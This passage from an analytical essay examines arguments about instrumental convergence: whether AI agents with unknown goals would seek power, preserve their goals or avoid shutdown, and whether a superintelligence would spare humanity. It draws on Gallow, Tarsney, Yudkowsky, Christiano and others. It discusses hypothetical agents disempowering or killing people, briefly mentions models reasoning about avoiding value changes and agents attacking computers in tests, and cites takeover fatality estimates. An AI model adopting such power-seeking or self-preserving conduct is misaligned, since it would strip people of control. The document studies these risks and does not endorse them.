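Thorstad's most damaging objection is that counting rearranged rewards doesn't show how any particular agent will behave. Suppose an agent in the two-room example values being off at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. It will switch itself off, even though most rearrangements of its values would lead it to do something else. Counting rearrangements matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged values.

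Thorstad compares this with a person who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping is best in only six of the 24 ways to rearrange these values among the outcomes, the same one in four as the off state. But nobody would conclude that this person had a three-quarters chance of being a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would lower the fraction without making the person more dangerous. Thorstad expects that even imperfect training and moral learning would make a superintelligent agent similarly unlikely to acquire the rearranged values.

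Krakovna and Kramar's theorem partly answers this objection, because it excludes goals that don't fit the agent's training. But it still assumes that the remaining goals are equally likely, which Thorstad disputes. A stronger reply has to explain why training would favour dangerous goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an agent with harmful long-term goals would behave well in training as long as it expected people to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards, so training would strengthen the harmful goals that led to it.

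Developers also have a reason to discard any agent that prefers to be off, because it does no work. This selects for agents that have something to gain by continuing to run, and it holds whether or not goals are random. But an agent can work hard and still stop when someone tells it to, and developers can reward it for stopping.

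## What can be predicted about an agent whose desires are unknown

Thorstad objects to counting rearranged goals because an agent's actual goal may be far more likely than the rearranged ones. This objection is much weaker if people have no idea what the agent wants. Gallow asks what anyone could predict about the agent's choices in this case. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent will have desires and that they might as well be random unless somebody designs them carefully.

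### Useful to have, but not worth pursuing

Bostrom infers that because resources, technology and the other items on his list would help with most goals, agents will probably pursue them. Gallow replies that being a billionaire might help him with his own goals, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take and he might well fail. Even if someone values a fortune at 1,000 and the leisure they would give up at 50, a 1% chance of success gives trying an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 − 50 = −40.

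Gallow's other example is an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Better technology might make it a faster courier, but developing that technology would delay the delivery. People often say that an AI "will be incentivised" to acquire something. Gallow thinks this phrase obscures the difference between the thing being useful to have, which is easy to show, and it being rational to try to get, which the argument for danger requires.

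One reply is that acquiring resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence than for a person. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. He is only partly right, because a more capable agent needs less time for the same job and fails less often, whatever it wants. But how much a given delay matters to an agent does depend on its desires, and every minute matters to the milk courier.

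### Drawing desires at random

Gallow represents an agent's desires by assigning a value to every world, or complete way things could turn out. He draws the values at random under three conditions. Every world has the same average value, each value is as likely to fall a given amount above that average as the same amount below it, and learning one world's value reveals nothing about any other's. He then fixes a decision with n options and asks whether the agent is more likely than 1 in n to choose a particular one.

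His agents can also care about the options themselves. An agent that calculates digits of pi might object to stopping to dismantle people, even if doing so would let it calculate faster afterwards. A world therefore includes the agent's choice, so two different options never lead to the same world.

He first finds that an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of two options. If it has only two options, nobody can predict its choice. With more options, or with several choices in a row, he finds three biases in its choices.

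The agent is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, at least if the values it places on outcomes follow a bell curve. Suppose one option leads to a certain outcome, and each of two others is a coin toss between two outcomes. Averaging two random values usually gives a less extreme result than drawing one, so the certain option is more likely than either coin toss to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst. The agent chooses it about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32% of the time.

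An agent with unknown desires also tends to preserve them. It might have two options: keep its present desires and choose between A and B later, or adopt new desires that will make it choose A. This gives three possible worlds: A with its present desires, B with its present desires, and A with new desires. If the values it assigns to these worlds are random and come from the same distribution, one of the first two is best two times in three, so the agent is more likely to keep its desires.

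Finally, the agent favours options that lead to more choices. Gallow describes a game in which the agent is offered a different prize each day and must either take it and end the game or wait. With ten prizes, the first has a one in ten chance of being the one the agent wants most, so there is a nine in ten chance that the agent waits on the first day.

He finds no general bias towards survival, better reasoning, better technology or acquiring resources. An agent that improves its own reasoning may even leave more to chance, because it can't tell what it will choose afterwards. Having more choices is also different from staying alive. In another of his games, an agent can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and if it survives it faces the same choice again. With a limit of five rounds, it can plan to play anywhere from none to five. If it is equally likely to adopt any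 of these six plans, it has a five in six chance of playing at least once, though playing all five rounds gives it a 40% chance of survival.

These results depend partly on whether agents stick to their plans. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and follows it, while a sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do later and treats that as fixed when it plans. In Gallow's example, an agent treats its own choices as evidence of what a perfect predictor foresaw. Yesterday, the predictor gave the agent 100 paperclips if it foresaw the agent handing one back.

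- The resolute agent plans to hand one back, does so even after learning of the prediction, and keeps 99.
- The sophisticated agent knows that it would refuse to pay once it learned the prediction, so it expects to end up with nothing. It pays 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, hands one back and is left with 9.

For a resolute agent, a series of choices is a single choice among plans, so Gallow's results about single decisions apply directly. The bias towards more choices holds for the resolute agent because most of its possible plans begin by waiting, and for the sophisticated agent because it compares today's prize with the best of all the later ones.

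A bias may not make any particular act likely. Gallow notes that someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. But he also proves that an agent with three options has at least a 25% chance of choosing any given one, including disempowering people if that is one of the three. The minimum halves with each further option, so the risk depends on how many options the agent has, which Gallow leaves open.

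### When similar worlds have similar values

A commenter on the 2023 draft of Gallow's paper argued that most agents with random desires would start by improving their technology or gaining resources, because this would give them more control over the world later. Gallow replied that more plans begin with a step that opens up options, but those plans also leave more to chance. He said these two facts bias the agent's choice in opposite directions, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger.

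The commenter answered that Gallow's first finding compares complete plans, whereas instrumental convergence is mainly a claim about first steps. Most of the best plans could begin by improving technology even if none of them had a better than even chance of beating any other plan. Similarly, in the game with the prizes, the first prize has an even chance of beating any single later prize but is rarely the best of all.

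The commenter also described a case with neither bias. An agent in a predictable world changes it in small steps, and better technology makes each step ten times as large without giving the agent more steps to choose from. Whether this helps depends on Gallow's assumption that the values of different worlds are independent.

A simpler case shows why. An agent has two moves, and on each it can turn a dial left, turn it right or leave it alone. A weak motor turns the dial one notch per move, so the dial can finish at −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. A strong motor turns it five notches per move, so it can finish at −10, −5, 0, 5 or 10. If every setting has an independent random value, neither motor is better on average, because each gives the agent five such values to choose from. But suppose the settings from −2 to 2 are all worth the same to the agent, while settings five notches apart still have independent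 values. Then the agent gains nothing by turning the dial with the weak motor, but with the strong motor there is a four in five chance that it can reach a setting it prefers to 0.

Other commenters criticised the assumption, arguing that an agent should value similar worlds similarly. An agent that wants a million paperclips presumably doesn't care much about an extra grain of sand. One commenter suggested drawing desires from a Gaussian process, which generates random functions that tend to have similar values at nearby points.

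This criticism is right. Technology and resources let an agent reach worlds that differ in ways it cares about, so the criticism weakens Gallow's negative findings about them. But it also weakens the bias towards more choices. If the nine later prizes are almost identical, waiting is best only about half the time, rather than 90% of the time. The same problem arises in Thorstad's Dreamland, because its many states are too alike to count separately.

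The commenter who suggested a Gaussian process also called the idea of a randomly selected goal arbitrary and argued that the only sensible probabilities for goals are those that real training produces. Gallow defended his choice as the most natural way to interpret a claim about unknown desires and invited critics to propose a better alternative.

### Power as a set of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) tries to defend the claim about power with fewer assumptions. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points, chance determines it at others, and every path ends in an outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent will do whenever it has a choice, so each strategy produces a lottery over the outcomes. An agent's power depends on the set of lotteries it can bring about.

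Tarsney's random agents maximise expected utility, and people know almost nothing else about them. Every way of rearranging an agent's utilities among the outcomes is equally likely, no range of utility functions has zero probability, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He does not assume independence. He defines four ways in which one position can be more powerful than another, and works out how likely a random agent is to choose the more powerful one:

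| Kind of power | What the more powerful position offers | Chance that a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other offers, and more | Above 50% |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other offers, with room to go further in every direction | 100% |
| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, but after swapping some outcomes' labels | At least 50% |
| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, but after swapping some outcomes' labels | Above 50% |

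An agent might be able to influence whether a town builds a library, a park or a pool. In one position it can guarantee the library or the park, and in another it can guarantee any of the three. The second position is more powerful because it includes every option in the first, plus the pool. One time in three, the pool is the agent's favourite, so it strictly prefers the second position. Otherwise the two positions are equally good and it picks one at random. Overall, it chooses the second position two times in three.

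To illustrate interiority, suppose there are three projects and an agent can be in one of two positions. The first lets it give any one project a 50% chance and the others 25% each. The second lets it give any one project an 80% chance and the others 10% each. Any agent that isn't indifferent between the projects prefers the second position, because it can give its favourite a higher chance.

The permuted versions don't depend on which particular outcomes an agent can influence. A choice between the park and the pool is more powerful in this sense than a guaranteed library, although the two positions have no outcomes in common. But more options don't always help. In Tarsney's counterexample, the first position gives the library a chance of 1/2, the park 1/3 and the pool 1/6. The second offers a choice of two lotteries, with chances, in the same order, of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.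 Since the pool's chance is always 1/6, agents choose the first position if they prefer the library to the park and the second if they prefer the park, so the odds are even despite the extra lottery.

Permuted interiority rules out such ties but doesn't guarantee that the agent chooses the more powerful position. Suppose one position gives an 80% chance of the library and a 10% chance of each of the other two outcomes, while another lets the agent set the chance of the park anywhere from 60% to 100% and divide the rest as it likes. The second position is more powerful, but an agent that wants only the library chooses the first, because the second gives it at most a 40% chance of the library.

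Gallow warned that some definitions of power make the claim trivial. If power means being able to get what one wants without giving anything up, it is obviously worth having, as free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his results also show that agents may make sacrifices for power. An agent that values one project at 1 and the others at 0 has an expected value of 0.5 in the 50% position and 0.8 in the 80% position. It would move from the first to the second as long as the risk of getting an outcome worth 0 instead was below 37.5%.

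Tarsney also uses his results to support parts of Bostrom's list. If an agent that stays alive could do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had died, survival leaves it at least as many lotteries to choose from as death. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power may expand the agent's set of available lotteries in every direction, though he admits that this is a considerable idealisation. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so inclusion and interiority rarely apply exactly.

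Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions about survival because they describe outcomes differently. An agent that stays alive and does nothing can produce the same outcome as its death only if outcomes leave out whether the agent is alive. If outcomes record the agent's choices, as Gallow's worlds do, no position can offer every outcome that another does. Of the four kinds of power, only permuted inclusion can then apply, and it guarantees no more than even odds. Tarsney's result is more useful for predicting an agent that cares about paperclips and not about how it gets them.

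Tarsney's permuted results also depend on treating all outcomes symmetrically, so they can't account for agents that assign closer values to similar outcomes than to dissimilar ones. His results for inclusion and interiority don't depend on this symmetry.

### Choices that power cannot rank

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents about whom people know so little. Suppose the agent in the town can either veto one project, which leaves the others with a 50% chance each, or promote one, which raises its chance to 60% and leaves the others with 20% each. Its expected utility depends on how easy it is to please:

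| | Two projects worth 1, one worth 0 | One project worth 1, two worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Veto one project | 1 | 0.5 |
| Promote one project | 0.8 | 0.6 |

An agent that likes most outcomes wants the power to veto the bad one, while an agent that dislikes most outcomes wants the power to promote the good one. A random agent will therefore probably choose the veto if most agents are easy to please, and promotion if most are hard to please. Nobody can say which choice is more likely without knowing something about how the agents got their goals. Turner and colleagues' formula assigns every state a number, but only by averaging over a particular distribution of rewards.

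An agent with unknown desires is easier to predict when it has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can have a higher expected utility, whatever the agent's goal. Nearly absolute power has almost as high an expected utility, because a small change in the available lotteries changes expected utility only slightly.

How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on how well it expects to do without it. Suppose its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0. If its present prospects are worth 0.2, it would accept up to an 80% chance of the worst outcome for a 20% chance of absolute power. If they are worth 0.95, it would accept at most a 5% chance of the worst outcome. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict very little in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and nobody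 can get close to absolute power.

He also considers agents that dislike seeking power in itself. He suggests that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals should think it just as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it, so the tendency to seek power might still hold on average. This is plausible for random agents but is weak evidence about trained ones, since developers can deliberately train against power-seeking.

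Tarsney doesn't show that agents would take power away from people. If friends are ordering pizza and each would accept anyone else's suggestion, each has absolute power over the order. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't give way. But Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. Gallow's results neither rule out nor establish such a chance.

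### Resources compared with what

Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means to say that acquiring resources promotes a goal. The obvious answer, that it makes success more likely, requires a baseline for comparison, and Sharadin's examples count against two possible baselines. The first is doing nothing. If a candidate will get a job only by leaving the university alone, doing nothing promotes the goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. The second is not doing the action in question. Suppose a candidate can get the job by writing to either the head of department or the dean, and would write to one if not the other. Writing to either promotes the goal, but neither letter raises the chance of success, because the candidate would otherwise have sent the other.

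Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a specific alternative. For nearly any goal, acquiring extreme resources is better than acquiring none, but this is dangerous only if those are the agent's only options. He compares it with saying that a man has a reason to cook and eat people, when he only has a reason to eat people rather than eat poison. Society could remove this danger by guaranteeing every agent a moderate income. The danger would remain if extreme resources were also better than moderate ones, but Sharadin argues that for many goals they aren't. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. He also argues that a different account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it more closely, doesn't support Bostrom's conclusion either.

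Sharadin's comparison is a useful correction to loose talk about incentives, but it is less of a problem for the argument about maximisers. An expected utility maximiser already compares all its options. Like the machine that fills the cauldron, it will go to extremes for a tiny increase in its chance of success, unless it would lose something it values by doing so. The gum buyer avoids this because the goal is small and urgent, but an agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible can always use more computers. Sharadin is right that we can't infer from complete ignorance of an agent's goals that it has an open-ended goal like this, so defenders have to argue for that from how people build and train AI.

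### Whether rational agents must keep their goals

Gallow's results support one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) denies that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. It distinguishes means-rationality, taking suitable steps towards one's goals, from ends-rationality, choosing those goals for good reasons. Bostrom's argument relies only on means-rationality. The paper argues that abandoning a goal does not violate means-rationality, because the agent never fails to take a step required by a goal it still has.

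In their example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers her some. Nobody offers her cake on Monday, and that night she gives up the goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines, so she never fails to act on the goal while she has it.

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan and colleagues argue that an agent can rationally set itself up to fail at a goal if it will no longer have that goal when the failure comes. A critic replied in the paper's online discussion with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. When Marian decides not to press the button, she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one. The critic argued that this decision not to take a necessary step makes her irrational, whatever she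 wants by the time she fails.

Much of the dispute is about how an agent evaluates its future. For example, an agent might make 10 paperclips a day and have ten days left. After the first day it could switch to wanting cakes, and would then bake 20 a day. If it judges both options by its present goal, keeping that goal is worth 100 paperclips and switching is worth 10. But if it judges each day by the goal it would have on that day, and counts a cake as much as a paperclip, switching is worth 10 + 9 × 20 = 190. An agent that judges in this second way has no general reason to preserve its goals, and would rather give itself goals that are easy to satisfy.

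An expected utility maximiser with preferences over outcomes is the first kind of agent, because it uses one utility function to evaluate the whole future. It will therefore keep its current goal unless changing that goal would better achieve it. The timing problem is a stronger objection to the broader claim that every rational agent has to protect its goals.

Southan and colleagues don't predict that AIs will abandon their goals. In the discussion, Southan agreed that an agent is usually more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps it, and claimed only that rationality doesn't forbid giving the goal up. Another critic argued that AIs will probably protect their goals anyway, because people tend to protect theirs and present models seem a bit like people. Some of these models have reasoned about avoiding changes to their values. Southan found the argument plausible, but pointed out that it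 depends on what particular AI systems are like, whereas Bostrom's thesis is supposed to hold even for minds unlike any we know.

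## Whether a powerful agent would spare people

An agent can protect its goals, avoid shutdown and gather resources without ruining anyone. Thorstad argues that writers on AI risk often jump from the claim that power would help with many goals to a much stronger claim, which he calls catastrophic goal pursuit. This is the claim that many intelligent agents would probably seek things like power to such a degree that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

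He compares such an agent with himself. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise on these values, but he wouldn't abandon them for a large gain. Very few people try to rule the world, partly, he thinks, because most people find the idea unappealing.

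A powerful agent with a slightly faulty goal might still spare people. An AI that placed a little too much value on people drinking green tea would have the wrong goal, but nobody would have to fear it. Thorstad describes two faults serious enough to make an agent dangerous. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In rapid swamping, it values something else enough that an achievable amount outweighs that harm. For example, an agent that scored the disempowerment of humanity at −1,000 and each theorem it proved at 1 would disempower humanity for 1,001 extra theorems. Swamping is a danger for any agent with an open-ended goal, unless extra successes gradually count for less.

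Thorstad doubts that capable systems will have either fault, because they understand what people mean. Russell imagined a superintelligence that has to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The refusal is good evidence that developers won't have to write goals as bare orders, but weak evidence of what a system would do with real power, since an agent with other goals could give the same answer. The bank comparison has a similar weakness, because Thorstad already knows that he has other values, whereas the dispute is about whether an AI will have them.

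States also seek power, and most of them don't destroy every rival. Rory Svarc uses this example against the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who had argued that alignment (giving AI systems the goals people want them to have) might well fail. The three philosophers have some sympathy with his objection, and accept that a state may care a little about people abroad. But states also deter one another, which requires roughly comparable strength, and people may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. A country that can't deter its neighbour has to hope that the neighbour cares about it or has some use for it.

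### A condition for sparing people

These considerations fit into a single inequality. An expected utility maximiser spares people if

V + G > C + R

- **V** is the value it places on people's survival and welfare for their own sake.
- **G** is what it gains by leaving them alone, such as trade or avoiding the cost of a fight.
- **C** is the value of the resources it gives up.
- **R** is the expected loss from leaving people free to interfere.

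The agent's own utility function measures all four. If the agent is indifferent to people, for the reasons given earlier, V is zero. If people also have nothing to offer the agent and can't resist it, G is zero, and even a tiny C or R is enough that the agent would not spare them.

R can easily be larger than C. Suppose the agent's whole future is worth 1, and giving up Earth's resources would reduce that by a billionth. If people have even a one-in-a-million chance of ruining its plans, R is a thousand times larger than C. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that the second might be a real rival to the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring people who were trying to avoid it.

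A commenter replies that a superintelligence could assign several AI guards to every human for about as much energy as the humans use. This seems right for an agent that already controls the world, though a weaker one might not have the resources for this. An agent could also reduce R by taking away people's computers and weapons, leaving them alive but powerless. Killing people is therefore harder to justify by the agent's own standards than disempowering them, and an argument that it would spare their lives doesn't show that it would leave them in charge.

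### The cost of a little sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) responds to the argument, sometimes made by people who expect AI to be harmless, that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence could leave Earth alone and use the rest. He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. By his calculation, it would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output if it left a hole so that light still reached Earth.

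The figure is correct. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of area πr², where r is Earth's radius, and sunlight spreads over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is Earth's distance from the Sun. The fraction that reaches Earth is

r²/(4d²) = (6.37 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.496 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77. The sum is the same tiny fraction of Arnault's wealth, but that gives him no reason to hand it over. Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault gave $77 each to random causes until his money ran out, he could fund only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible causes than that. In the inequality, a small C doesn't help people if V and G are both zero.

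Soares makes the same point about the energy stored in living things. The Sun has vastly more, but an indifferent agent would use both, as long as it got more energy from the living things than it spent collecting it. He adds that an agent could kill everyone without touching them, because Earth would freeze once the agent's solar collectors blocked the sunlight.

These arguments refute the claim that the size of the solar system protects people from an indifferent agent. They don't show that the agent will be indifferent, and Yudkowsky says he is refuting only one bad argument. An agent that cared about people could keep them alive with much less energy than Earth receives from the Sun. He notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Sparing the oceans and forests as well would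 take far more energy, but still almost nothing compared with the Sun's output.

### Whether slight concern is enough

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that a powerful AI would give up so little by sparing people that even a slight preference about them could decide what happens to them. In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone. He thinks most of this gain would come from developing faster, since keeping Earth habitable might delay the AI by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources today is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving nature, and even on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

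Whether slight concern for people is enough to make an agent spare them depends on how it combines its aims. Suppose an agent could use the Sun's whole output to make 10³⁰ paperclips, of which Earth's share of the light would make about 4.5 × 10²⁰. If it values each human life as much as a million paperclips, eight billion people are worth only 8 × 10¹⁵ paperclips to it, so it takes the light. It would spare them only if it valued each life at more than about 57 billion paperclips. The same thing happened to the woodland in the earlier land example when the goal gave it a small weight but no diminishing returns.

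The result is different if the value of paperclips grows only with the logarithm of their number. Giving up Earth's light then lowers the agent's utility by about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ units, whether it would otherwise have made 10³⁰ paperclips or 10⁴⁰. If people's survival adds a billionth of a unit, the agent spares them. Christiano's argument therefore works for an agent that divides its resources among many aims, as people do, but it can fail for one that values every additional paperclip equally.

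Christiano and Soares also disagree about whether an AI would have any such concern. In the discussion of Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano says that humans are the only known example of highly intelligent minds, and that they care at least a little about what weaker creatures want. By his account, Yudkowsky attributes this to a series of accidents, such as early humans' need to trade favours and their use of empathy to predict one another, and infers that an AI is very unlikely to be kind. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion, because if many separate accidents made people kinder, other accidents probably have the same effect on other minds. AI systems also learn from human writing, and their training rewards them for treating people well.

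Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole. Christiano has the better case on whether we can be nearly certain that a powerful AI wouldn't spare people. He argues that we can't, because a complicated system's motives could include many small concerns and nobody knows how to rule them out. But the kindness of one species, humans, is weak evidence that a system made so differently would be kind.

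An AI that cared slightly about people might also act on that concern in ways they would hate. Soares suggests that he might pay $5 to satisfy the wishes of every fish, but he would rather spend the money helping them develop minds that understand friendship. The fish might not see that as a favour. One commenter says he likes chickens and wishes them well, but wouldn't mind a future without them. Similarly, an AI that cared about something like humans might replace them with creatures it liked better.

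Christiano replies that ordinary people try something else when the person they are helping dislikes the help. They respect that person's autonomy, which doesn't require a perfect theory of what is good for that person. Another commenter asks why a helper who was afraid of doing damage wouldn't just leave the creatures alone. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, someone suggests that an AI might learn to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. It wouldn't want to create humans, but it would leave them alone because they were there first, and it would do the same for intelligent octopuses.

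This would protect people better than a fondness for human-like things, which replacements for humans could satisfy. Soares's worry is more serious for an agent that pushes its preferences to extremes, because edge instantiation can affect kindness as it can any other goal.

An AI that inherits a little human kindness may inherit other motives too, such as enjoying power over others or the suffering of enemies. A commenter on *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* argues that a little human kindness is compatible with anything from the Buddha to Stalin. Christiano agrees that an AI might have preferences about people that conflict with what those people want, but he objects to the confident prediction that it won't care about them at all.

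These arguments have led some researchers to lower their estimates of how many people would die. Christiano thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions. In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, first gave a 50% chance that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people. He later revised this to about 20%, and gave a 40% chance that it would kill more than half. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he expects a large share of people to die but thinks extinction is unlikely. These figures are personal judgements, and neither researcher thinks the chance of survival makes a takeover acceptable.

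### Trade

Even an agent with no concern for people might spare them if it gained enough from them. Economists have a well-known reason to expect gains from trade, called comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that take these times to make food:

| | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45. The trade saves both countries time, even though Freedonia is faster at making both foods.

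But this shows only that trading is better than not trading. The agent in the earlier metal example also gained from trade, but it stopped trading once force took little enough effort. Yudkowsky gives the example of Native Americans, whose labour wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. Horses had plenty of work until people had cars, and then the number of horses fell sharply. Soares says that the remaining horses exist because some people like them, so they now depend on V instead of G.

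Trade would protect people from a superintelligence only if they could use Earth's resources to produce something it valued more than what it could make with them itself. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. He is probably right about an agent that can build better workers than humans, but until an agent can do that, trade could matter a great deal.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose using the law to increase the gains from peace. They argue that people and human-level AI systems with conflicting goals will by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. These illustrative scores, with people's first, show how this works:

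| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI keeps the peace, people get 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace too. If the AI attacks, people get 1 by attacking and 0 otherwise. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little to change this. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies do. People and AIs could then make many small trades over a long period, and Salib and Goldstein expect the gains to far exceed those from war. They compare this with how economic ties help keep the peace between countries.

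Suppose trade raises the score for mutual peace to 6 each. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 5, so neither side has a reason to start a war. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so the two sides have to trust each other. The peace would break down if the AI became strong enough to get 7 from an attack, or if human work lost so much value that mutual peace was worth only 4 to the AI. Property rights might help an AI become that strong. The proposal is most promising while the two sides are fairly evenly matched, and it needs courts that can enforce their judgments against an AI.

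Somebody else could also reward an agent for sparing people. Christiano suggests that people or other civilisations could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward those that treat people kindly. Suppose an agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is in such a test, with a reward worth 1% of everything it could otherwise have. The expected reward is 10⁻⁸ of that total, about 22 times what the agent would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight. But this is too speculative to rely on. Other testers might reward different behaviour, such as building gold statues, and the agent would have to guess which testers were more likely.

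### Limited goals, caution and rivals

An agent with a limited goal may have little use for Earth's resources, which makes C very small. R might still be large enough to matter if people could undo what the agent had achieved. Yudkowsky also doubts that developers would stop at such agents. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that ran off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

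He adds that training might give an AI a goal with a hundred parts, and that it would want to enclose the Sun if even one part always required a little more energy. But Christiano's argument applies to the same agent, since another part might be a concern for people. The more varied an AI's motives are, the more likely it is to have both a desire for more energy and a concern for people, and the outcome then depends on how it weighs them.

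Caution could make an agent either more or less dangerous. An agent that expects to do well without a fight has little reason to start one. If half the world's resources would give an AI 95% of what it wants, it will share the world with people rather than fight for a 90% chance of winning everything. But if sharing also carries a 10% chance that people will later destroy it, sharing is worth only 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, which is less than the 0.9 it expects from fighting, so it fights. Cappelen and colleagues also warn that AIs may live in hostile conditions, where people keep replacing them, take the products of their work and frustrate most of their goals. Such treatment would make peace less attractive to an AI that might otherwise have accepted it.

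An AI can lose much more by sparing people when it has powerful rivals. A single AI in control of the world might lose a billionth of its resources if sparing people delayed it by a month. But if it were racing a rival, and the delay reduced its final share from 51% to 50%, it would lose ten million times as much. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. The AIs could also make peace with one another and leave people out of the agreement, as colonial powers sometimes did with the peoples whose land they divided.

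But some of the AIs might care about people. In a simple model by Cappelen and colleagues, this possibility makes several superintelligences safer than one. If each AI has a 10% chance of having goals that protect people, people have a 10% chance of surviving with a single AI. If there are many AIs and they bargain peacefully, the friendly ones end up with about 10% of the resources, which is vastly more than people need. However, the friendly AIs may be weaker than the others, the AIs may go to war instead of bargaining, and a single hostile AI might be able to kill everyone before the friendly ones could stop it. Cappelen and colleagues therefore find it hard to tell whether one superintelligence or several would be safer.

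## What tests and incidents with AI systems show

Researchers can now check parts of the argument on real systems. They have given language models thousands of choices to see whether a utility function fits the answers. Since the summer of 2026 they have also been able to study agents that attacked other people's computers to do well in a test.

### Whether a utility function fits models' choices

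Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested steps 1 to 3 directly in *Utility Engineering*. They had 23 language models choose between pairs of events from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, then fitted a utility function to each model's answers, allowing for some random variation.

The fit was better for larger models. Random answers would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three events, but the largest models' preferences were circular in less than 1% of sets. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models gave the highest-utility answer more than 60% of the time.

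Defenders of the argument could have predicted this trend, but it gives little support to their explanation. These models lost nothing by answering inconsistently, so they had no waste to avoid. They may instead have picked up a consistent set of opinions from human writing. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities also resemble one another, and suspect shared training text is the reason.

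The test doesn't settle Thornley's objection about completeness either. The models had to answer A or B, so a model with a preferential gap would look the same as an indifferent one. Telling them apart would require Thornley's test of improving one option slightly.

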